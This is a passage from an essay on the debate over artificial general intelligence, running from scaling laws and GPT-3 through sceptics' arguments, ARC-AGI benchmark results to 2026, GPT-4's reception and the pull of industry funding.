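| Data | 0.095 | 6% | About 1,500 times |
| Computation, spent as efficiently as possible | 0.050 | 3% | About a million times |

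The returns diminished steeply, but the trend relating loss to computation held over eight orders of magnitude, and details of a network's design, such as its depth, made little difference within a wide range. The researchers could therefore estimate a larger model's loss before anyone paid to train it. Earlier sponsors of general systems had never had such an estimate. Loss did not measure general intelligence, but it fell predictably as a company spent more.

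Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computation to train larger models. With ten times the computation, they would make the model about five times as large and use only twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that Kaplan and colleagues had undervalued data, and that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

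Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory to explain the scaling laws. They also expected the curves to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that the trends would break down at or before about a trillion parameters.

### Two readings of GPT-3

Knowing what a model's loss will be is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". For example, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get a ten-digit answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90 per cent, it will get the whole answer right 35 per cent of the time. Sums are also so rare in ordinary text that learning to do them hardly changes the average loss.

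OpenAI's results for GPT-3, published in May 2020, included an example of this. A version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time and three-digit numbers less than a tenth of the time. The full version, with 175 billion parameters, got nearly all the two-digit sums and 80 per cent of the three-digit sums right. By the formula relating loss to parameter count, the full version's loss should have been only about 18 per cent lower than the smaller version's.

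GPT-3 also didn't need retraining for each task. A user could type a few examples of a task, such as translation or question answering, followed by a new case, and the model would continue the pattern. Four years earlier, the Stanford panel had written that each application took years of specialised research. But GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it usually failed at five-digit addition.

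The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in July 2020 that GPT-3 was showing "hints of general intelligence". Enthusiasts reasoned that if a hundredfold increase in size had produced so many new abilities, another might produce more, and that companies could afford it.

Sceptics pointed to GPT-3's mistakes. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story in which a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and the model continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. They took this as a sign that the model had learned how words go together without learning about the world. LeCun compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the Moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes, which might break altitude records but would never get there. Altman himself said the hype was "way too much" and called the model an early glimpse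 of what was coming.

The scaling laws couldn't settle this dispute. They supported the enthusiasts' belief that larger models would predict text better, but nobody had a law for predicting which abilities those models would gain, or whether mistakes like the one about the juice would disappear. One such mistake was also poor evidence of a permanent limit, because a larger model might not make it.

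In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of 604 control tasks. Nando de Freitas, a research director at the company, declared that "the game is over" and that the only remaining work was scaling. Marcus replied in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (Scientific American, 2022) that the same old problems still held back the newest systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

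## 2017 to 2026: arguments that learning machines will fall short

Ng and the Stanford panel had mainly said that they saw no path from the systems of the 2010s to general intelligence. Other sceptics gave reasons why machines that learn from data would fall short. Readers can check the premises of these arguments more easily than they can check an expert's impression. One argument is that no machine could ever match people, but most are only that current methods won't, or won't soon.

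### Minds as systems that nobody can model

The boldest claim comes from Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, whose 2022 book is called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already set out the argument in steps:

1. There can be no mathematical model of how people behave in conversation.
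2. Computers can only run mathematical models, so no program can reproduce that behaviour.
3. A machine that can't reproduce it is not an AGI.
4. Therefore there can be no AGI.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises, especially the first. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends that premise by arguing that people and their surroundings are complex systems. Such systems never settle into equilibrium, they depend on context, and the range of states they can be in keeps changing. They are also "non-ergodic", meaning that what happens to one system over time can differ from the average over many systems.

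Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 and the typical player has 52 cents.

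Machine learning normally relies on the assumption that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption is always false for human behaviour, so good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance in the future.

But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet one line of algebra models it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are not so simple, which is true, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make them impossible to model. They are also strict materialists who say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. So they already accept that one physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it, and they need a reason why a machine couldn't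 do the same.

Their reason is that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain, which contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles. This is a good answer to the argument that AGI must be achievable because a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They have an equally good answer to people who cite the universal approximation theorem. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. These answers only defeat two attempts to prove that AGI is possible. Engineers don't need a brain's equations to reproduce what it does, and they trained language models without first writing down equations for conversation.

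Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, allow that machines can partly emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. This concession weakens their argument considerably, because most definitions of AGI require matching human performance, not completely emulating the mind. The premise that no program can converse has also become hard to maintain, although language models still make mistakes in long conversations.

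They make the only argument, of the six considered here, that AGI is impossible. They accept that flaws in benchmarks don't prove their case. Their one testable prediction is that machines will fail on test material absent from their training data if testers keep the material hidden and keep renewing it.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five co-authors accept that the mind is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program in practice by learning from data.

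They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect records of situations and of how people behave in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs a program, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might. For example, if there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them, a random choice is humanlike 20 per cent of the time, and her program only has to beat that by a small margin. In symbols, her program *A* has to satisfy

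Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she trains a program.

By this theorem, Ingenia's problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows explosively as situations become more complex. The proof is a reduction, showing that a fast solution to her problem would also solve the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022 under a standard assumption in computer science.

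Perfect-vs-Chance supplies pairs consisting of a string *x* and a single bit *y*, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to work out which. The reduction goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method *M* solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to *M*, as if each *x* were a situation and each *y* a person's response. There are two possible responses and one is right, so chance is 50 per cent.
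3. *M* produces a program. Test the program on fresh pairs and count how often it predicts *y*.
4. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats 50 per cent, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
6. This answer is very probably right. If a perfect predictor exists, *M* will find something better than chance, and if none exists, there is nothing for *M* to find.
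7. So *M* would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore *M* can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. Their claim is about what is practical, but if the theorem applied to AGI, waiting longer would hardly help.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2, where the proof uses *M*. The proof begins by supposing that *M* can learn from data about human behaviour. Step 2 then gives *M* data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that never occur in human behaviour. That supposition doesn't imply that *M* would work on those. If *M* must work on every pattern that a computer can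 generate quickly, the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns, and researchers have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can do that.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with photograph labels. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also imply that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, yet AlexNet learned to do this in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker than a fixed level.

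Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. A chess player makes only legal moves, for instance, which eliminates most possibilities. Every learning method also has inductive biases, tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others, and AlexNet did well partly because its biases suited photographs. A defender of the theorem could cite human behaviour that really is unlearnable, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. But people can't predict the output without the key either, so it is not reasonable to require AGI to do so.

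This objection invalidates the proof, but Guerzhoy points out that it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. Other evidence suggests that it is, at least for some learners. Children learn to behave like people from a few years' experience, although they start with a brain shaped by evolution. Language models also do far better than chance on written text. A model choosing at random among 50,000 tokens would give the right one a probability of 0.002 per cent, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies about 20 per cent for a model of GPT-3's size. It is therefore hard to believe, at least for text, Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even their low standard.

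### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the more modest argument that predictions of human-level AI tend to rest on four fallacies, which helps explain why they are overconfident. When she received her doctorate in 1990, after a period of failed promises had hurt the field, she was told not to put the term "artificial intelligence" on her job applications.

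One fallacy is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any improvement in a program is a step towards AGI. Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Deep Blue is a good example, because its methods led to little outside chess. Mitchell also lists a description of GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. That example looks much worse now, because GPT-3's successors used the same basic method and could do many more tasks.

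Another mistake, the one behind Moravec's paradox, is to assume that tasks people find easy are easy for machines. Ng wrote in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thought this vastly underestimated how much people do unconsciously, and gave conversation and walking along a crowded pavement as examples of what is hardest for machines. Within two years, ChatGPT made conversation a much less convincing example, while robots have progressed more slowly on everyday physical tasks.

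Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint about misleading names from programs to benchmarks. Machines had beaten people on tests such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a machine can sometimes get the right answers through statistical shortcuts, without having the skill the test is named after. This criticism has held up best, because companies now rely on benchmark scores even more than they did in 2021.

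The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human thought depends heavily on the body and emotions, and she doubts that hardware comparable to the brain mainly needs the right software. But a machine doesn't have to think as people do, and language models can write programs and explain jokes without a body. A body, or at least experience of controlling one, seems more important for the cook in Marcus's test.

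Mitchell questions how soon AGI will arrive and how confidently people predict it, not whether it is possible. She gives good reasons to doubt a forecast of imminent AGI, but a badly argued forecast can still come true. We also can't get a date from "harder than we think", just as we couldn't from Hofstadter's remark about complexity.

### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus's main argument is that neural networks are unreliable. They do well on cases similar to their training data, but their performance on others is unpredictable. The world keeps producing unfamiliar cases, and a general intelligence has to deal with them, so he concludes that larger networks and more data won't be enough. He thinks AGI is possible but will need other methods, in particular ones that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules.

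Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. That same year, a Tesla drove into a parked jet after its owner summoned it across an airfield. Marcus used the accident as an example of failure in unfamiliar situations, since jets are presumably rare in a car's training data. A better-documented case came from Go in February 2023. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any human player. Researchers had used another program to search for weaknesses, and Pelrine learned the winning strategy from it. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones, a threat most human players would have noticed.

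In 2025 researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which the General Problem Solver had tackled in the 1950s. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely as the number grew, even when the researchers supplied the procedure. Marcus treated this as strong support for his view, and Landgrebe and Smith cite the same study. But the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and the longest answers would exceed the models' output limits. Critics of the study found that models could write a short program to print all the moves. People would also make mistakes writing out thousands of moves by hand.

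The University of Amsterdam's *an 8 year old defeats ai* (2025) reports a study of analogies that is harder to dismiss. Claire Stevenson, Mitchell and two colleagues asked children, adults and language models questions such as "if ab becomes ac, what does jk become?" They then asked similar questions with Greek letters and with an invented sequence of symbols. Children and adults transferred the rule easily, while the models did much worse on the unfamiliar material. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from the study how 2026 models would do.

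Marcus was still making his argument in 2026, and he is right that systems still fail in unexpected ways. But he can always point to a new failure, and a later model may not repeat it, as with GPT-3's story about the juice. A better measure is how often a system fails on problems it hasn't seen, and whether that rate is falling. Finding this out requires a test with hidden problems.

### LeCun and Hassabis

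Yann LeCun thinks the phrase "general intelligence" is misleading because human intelligence is highly specialised. He also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI.

LeCun's first point led to a public argument with Demis Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun argued that a brain can do only a minute fraction of all possible visual tasks. Suppose the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off, and a task assigns a yes or no answer to each pattern. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. Even if each of the brain's 10^14 connections stored 100 bits, the brain could be set up in at most 2^(10^16) ways. The exponent in that number has 17 digits, while the exponent in the number of tasks has about 300,000. In LeCun's view, people seem general to themselves because they never think of the tasks they can't do.

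Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. People evolved to hunt and gather, and they went on to invent chess and airliners. LeCun answered that they were partly arguing about words. He objected to calling human-level intelligence "general", and said that being able to compute something in principle is of little use if it takes far too long.

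Hassabis has the stronger argument, for much the same reason that Guerzhoy is right about the Ingenia theorem. Nearly all the tasks LeCun counts are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to do. LeCun's argument also gives no reason to think that machines can't match people, because if human intelligence is specialised, a machine has less to match.

LeCun's case against language models is more substantial. He argues that they learn mostly from text, which leaves out much of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that they generate answers one token at a time without really planning. If the chance of a fatal error at each token is *e*, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains none is

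(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 tokens, this gives 37 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Reasoning models do check and revise their work, and if they caught nine errors out of ten, the figure would rise to 90 per cent. So the formula explains why long tasks are difficult, but it doesn't set a limit.

LeCun also compares the data a child receives through sight with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and their eyes have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes, at roughly 2 million bytes a second. That is similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. But neighbouring moments of vision are mostly alike, so much of the visual data is redundant. Blind children also develop normal intelligence without it. The comparison is a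 good reason to train on video as well as text, which companies already do, but a weaker reason to abandon language models.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a network that predicts the consequences of actions in an abstract form rather than in every detail. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of data from robots. Robot arms using it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the data. This is promising evidence for his method, but it doesn't show that other methods will fail. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models, so he has a stake in the question, as Hassabis does. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, so his argument is about how and when they will.

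### Chollet turns an objection into a test

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made his objection measurable. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill by giving a system enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In outline, a system's intelligence on a task is

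difficulty of generalising to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but Chollet would rate the first much higher. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reasonably questions whether everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

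The argument that follows is that general intelligence requires efficient learning, and that high scores on familiar tasks are no evidence of it. This allows for AGI in principle but denies that the usual successes show it is getting closer. To measure what they miss, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented task in the same format, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

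```
Example 1           Example 2           Test

0 3 0     0 0 0     2 0 0     0 0 0     6 0 8     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 7  →  2 0 0     6 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 5     0 3 5     4 0 0     4 0 7     0 1 0     ? ? ?
```

The coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another cell, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 6 0 0 and 6 1 8. Grids in the real tasks can be as large as 30 by 30. The tasks rely only on ideas people acquire very early, such as objects, basic geometry and simple physics. According to Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chollet designed 1,000 tasks by hand and kept 600 hidden.

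In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest on the hidden tasks, and the winner solved about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did little on its own to raise scores. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 87.5 per cent with a very large amount of computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder version called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its tasks, compared with 30 seconds for a task in the original.

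| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner, with limited computing | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | By March 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Leading model | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best frontier model | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

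Some of the gain on the first two tests may come from preparation rather than better reasoning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that developers had, intentionally or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar tasks. While solving one task, Gemini 3 used the colour that ARC assigns to each number, although nobody had told it about either ARC or its colours. A developer can generate millions of such tasks, check the answers automatically and train a model on the solutions, which would make it more skilled at the tests without necessarily improving its reasoning.

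### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this harder. It consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and then reach it. Most of the games used for scoring are hidden, and the designers tried to make each one different from existing games and from the others.

The score measures how efficiently a system learns a game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gives the score for each level as (*h* / *a*)^2, capped at 1.15, where *h* is the number of actions a typical person needs to finish the level and *a* is the number the machine needs. A machine that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, where the levels are weighted from 1 to 6, a machine that matches people on the first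 four levels and fails the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48 per cent. If it needs twice as many actions as a person on those four levels, it scores 12 per cent.

The early score of 0.5 per cent may therefore include levels that machines finished very inefficiently, so it doesn't mean that they could finish only one level in 200. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone solves them all.

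The foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The scores differ because they used different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. The foundation uses the standard harness, which gave the lower score, for comparisons because it treats every company's model alike. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model can take into account at one time. A long game produces a lot of material, and a model that loses track of its earlier discoveries has to make them again.

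The lower score is therefore better for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other models. If nobody tailored the features to these games, the higher score is more relevant to what a machine can do, because memory is part of any intelligent system.

Small changes in presentation can also have a large effect. When Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game as a grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture of the same grid it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write programs it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. He ran each version only once, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the results suggest that some failures on ARC-AGI-3 come from difficulty with reading the grid rather than with the reasoning the designers meant to test.

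Banwait's own system scored 16.53 per cent on a hidden set of games under the contest's rules, which allow one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. The first interim winner had scored 1.21 per cent. His table also lists self-reported scores of 95 to 100 per cent on the public games for several systems that used leading models, but nobody had independently checked those scores, and developers could study the games beforehand. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found a similar gap on ARC-AGI-2 between systems with unlimited computing and those in the contest, so progress has been much slower for anyone who can't spend heavily on computing.

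### Efficiency and lasting memory

The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against the claim that learning machines can't handle anything outside their training data. They count directly against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, since the games are hidden and the machines had to discover the rules while playing. They also weaken Marcus's argument, although a game with a few buttons is much more orderly than a kitchen or a busy road. They don't refute Chollet's criticism of scaling as people practised it before 2024. According to the foundation, language models without an added reasoning stage still did poorly on even the original ARC tasks in March 2026.

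The scores also don't show that machines learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's original sense. His definition divides by all of a system's knowledge and experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions the system takes during a game. By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, something like 100,000 times as many words. The child also has a head start from evolution, but if Kurzweil is roughly right that the genome compresses to 50 million bytes, that head start can't include anything close to the contents of those trillions of tokens.

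If a model needs more examples than a person to learn a task, that may not matter to a company that can train it once and run millions of copies. It matters more in subjects with little data, or where each attempt is slow and expensive, such as running a new kind of factory. A machine might match people on most tasks and still need far more examples to learn an unusual one.

Learning after deployment is a separate weakness. People get better at a job over months, but companies generally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so whatever the model works out during a task has to stay in its context or in saved notes. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the related question of whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 task has acquired a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. The memory features behind GPT-6 Astra's higher score suggest that good notes can help a model considerably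 within a single game. Without such notes, a model that has mastered a game will have to learn it again in a new session.

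## 2023 to 2026: companies adopt AGI as their goal and researchers divide

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Eight days later, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper of about 150 pages on an early version of GPT-4. They wrote that the model could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. One of them was Eric Horvitz, who had organised the AAAI's sceptical panel at Asilomar in 2009.

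### Testing GPT-4 with a unicorn

Bubeck's team avoided standard benchmarks because GPT-4 had trained on so much text that it might have seen the answers. They invented unusual tasks and judged the results themselves. In the best-known one, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for scientific diagrams. The version they tested could handle only text, yet its code produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. To check that it hadn't memorised a drawing, they altered the code, deleted the part that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, and it correctly placed the horn on the head.

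They also reported failures. When they asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88, then wrote out the steps and got 92, the correct answer. On random problems of this form with single-digit numbers, it was right only 58 per cent of the time when it answered straight away. The team blamed the fact that such models write one token after another, without planning ahead or going back.

Other researchers couldn't repeat the tests, because the public never had access to that version of GPT-4. OpenAI also kept the model's training data secret, so nobody could be sure which tasks were new to it. Bubeck's team admitted that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal". Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for "P.R. pitches".

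The paper was good evidence that GPT-4 had an unusual range, because a single success is enough to show that a model can do something. But readers couldn't reliably judge how often GPT-4 would succeed, because the team chose which examples to print.

### Changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." His new guess was 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

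He gave two main reasons. The first was that GPT-4 seemed to have far more knowledge than any person, though he guessed that it had only about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so backpropagation might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses. The second was that thousands of copies of a model can learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. The first reason is weaker because OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, and because the model was trained on far more text than any person could read, which explains much of its knowledge without a better learning method.

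Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years. Hofstadter, who had once expected it to take centuries, told an interviewer that summer that it was "traumatic" to have some of his deepest beliefs collapse.

These reversals suggest that the earlier doubts were sincere. Hinton was already famous and well funded, so neither money nor his reputation had forced him to call general intelligence distant, and he changed his estimate after seeing what the new models could do. But three famous researchers who changed their minds are not a representative sample, and LeCun, who knew the technology equally well, still thought language models would not achieve general intelligence.

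That September, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a warning against extrapolation much like the one Brooks had given in 2017. The warning was still sound, though it did not indicate when the trend would end.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that researchers who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies investing in them. If he is right, the difference of opinion between academics and companies doesn't show that either group has better information, and neither group's opinion is as independent as it looks.

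### Four reasons for resisting the claim

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published the essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". The best models could discuss almost any subject, do many kinds of tasks in many languages, and follow new instructions without retraining. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was primitive by later standards.

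They suggested four reasons why people were reluctant to agree:

1. People are sceptical about ways of measuring AGI. A model can pass a bar exam and still be unable to practise law.
2. Some researchers are committed to other theories, such as the idea that intelligence requires explicit symbols and rules.
3. Many people believe that human or biological minds are special, and they often confuse intelligence with consciousness.
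4. People worry about what AGI would do to the economy, including who would profit from it and who would lose.

The first is a good reason for doubt, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly accepted it. The other three are mostly about motives, and someone with a bad motive for rejecting a claim can still be right to reject it. The list leaves out the simplest objection, that the models of 2023 did many tasks worse than a competent adult. This objection matters only to people who think AGI must be competent as well as general.

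Agüera y Arcas still held this view in 2026, when he told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can then acquire much broader abilities. Musser points out that language does not play this role in people, since someone who loses the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning as people do, and that they can call on other programs for tasks they do poorly.

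### The incentives reverse

Researchers who wanted to build general systems had trouble finding sponsors in the 1990s, but by 2023 some of the world's richest companies were competing to hire such researchers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that year that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They also reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford's AI Index, which uses a broader category of "notable" models, put industry's share at nearly 90 per cent in 2024.

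University researchers can't afford to compete with companies. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that most had between one and eight graphics processors for a project. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, had taken 64 processors three days to train. Khandelwal's team made the training more efficient and reproduced the model with four processors in 18 days. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 12,000 times as much computation, so at the same rate those four processors would need almost 600 years to train it.

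Academics can still study small models, devise tests, or analyse the models that companies release, but they can't find out for themselves whether a much larger model will become more general. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* adds that companies' access to computing gives them an advantage in setting the field's goals, and that plans for public computing, such as the American NAIRR programme, are still far from matching that access.

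Interest in general intelligence returned once investors funded it, and those investors were responding to technical results. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after the company had shown that a language model could write passable paragraphs. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion. Technical success and funding reinforced each other, so the renewed interest doesn't show that a lack of money alone had held the field back.

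### Six traps

As companies adopted AGI as a goal, some researchers argued that the rest of the field should drop it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues made the fullest case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. They think talk of AGI worsens six "traps", or problems with how AI researchers choose goals.

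| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of consensus | People use one term for different goals | Press reports and advertisements mention AGI as if everyone agreed on what it was |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers called a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual scene evidence of "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice of values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence |
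| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives determine the goal | Researchers chase top benchmark scores, although these say little about how useful a system is |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for | Engineers can't test a system under standard conditions if it is meant for any environment |
| Normalized exclusion | A few people choose a goal that affects everyone | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit |

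Legg and Hutter's formula illustrates the third trap, because it favours simple environments although nothing in mathematics requires anyone to value those most. The fifth is also a practical problem for buyers. A hospital can ask for the error rate of a program that reads X-rays, but there is no equivalent figure for a program sold as able to do anything.

The goal lottery argument also counts against narrow research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of neural networks, which the field neglected for decades while industry funded expert systems. General intelligence was arguably neglected in the same way. They recommend pluralism, with the field pursuing many specific goals at once and dividing its computing power among them. In 1995 that policy would have meant more money for people like Nilsson. Their argument is therefore a good one against making AGI the field's only goal,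 but a much weaker one against working on it.

Defenders of the goal answer that the field should improve its definitions rather than give up the aim. Morris and colleagues tried to do this by defining levels of AGI, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Defenders also want a single large aim to unify a scattered field, as Wang did when he complained that AI's subfields had no common foundation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions might avoid some of the traps, but reply that the word carries so much cultural weight that careful definitions won't stop companies from using it to ask for money and power. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which is hard to disagree with but at least as vague as AGI.

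### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University raise a different objection in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They accept that AI may eventually change society as much as electricity did, but they doubt that it will do so suddenly and think that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for.

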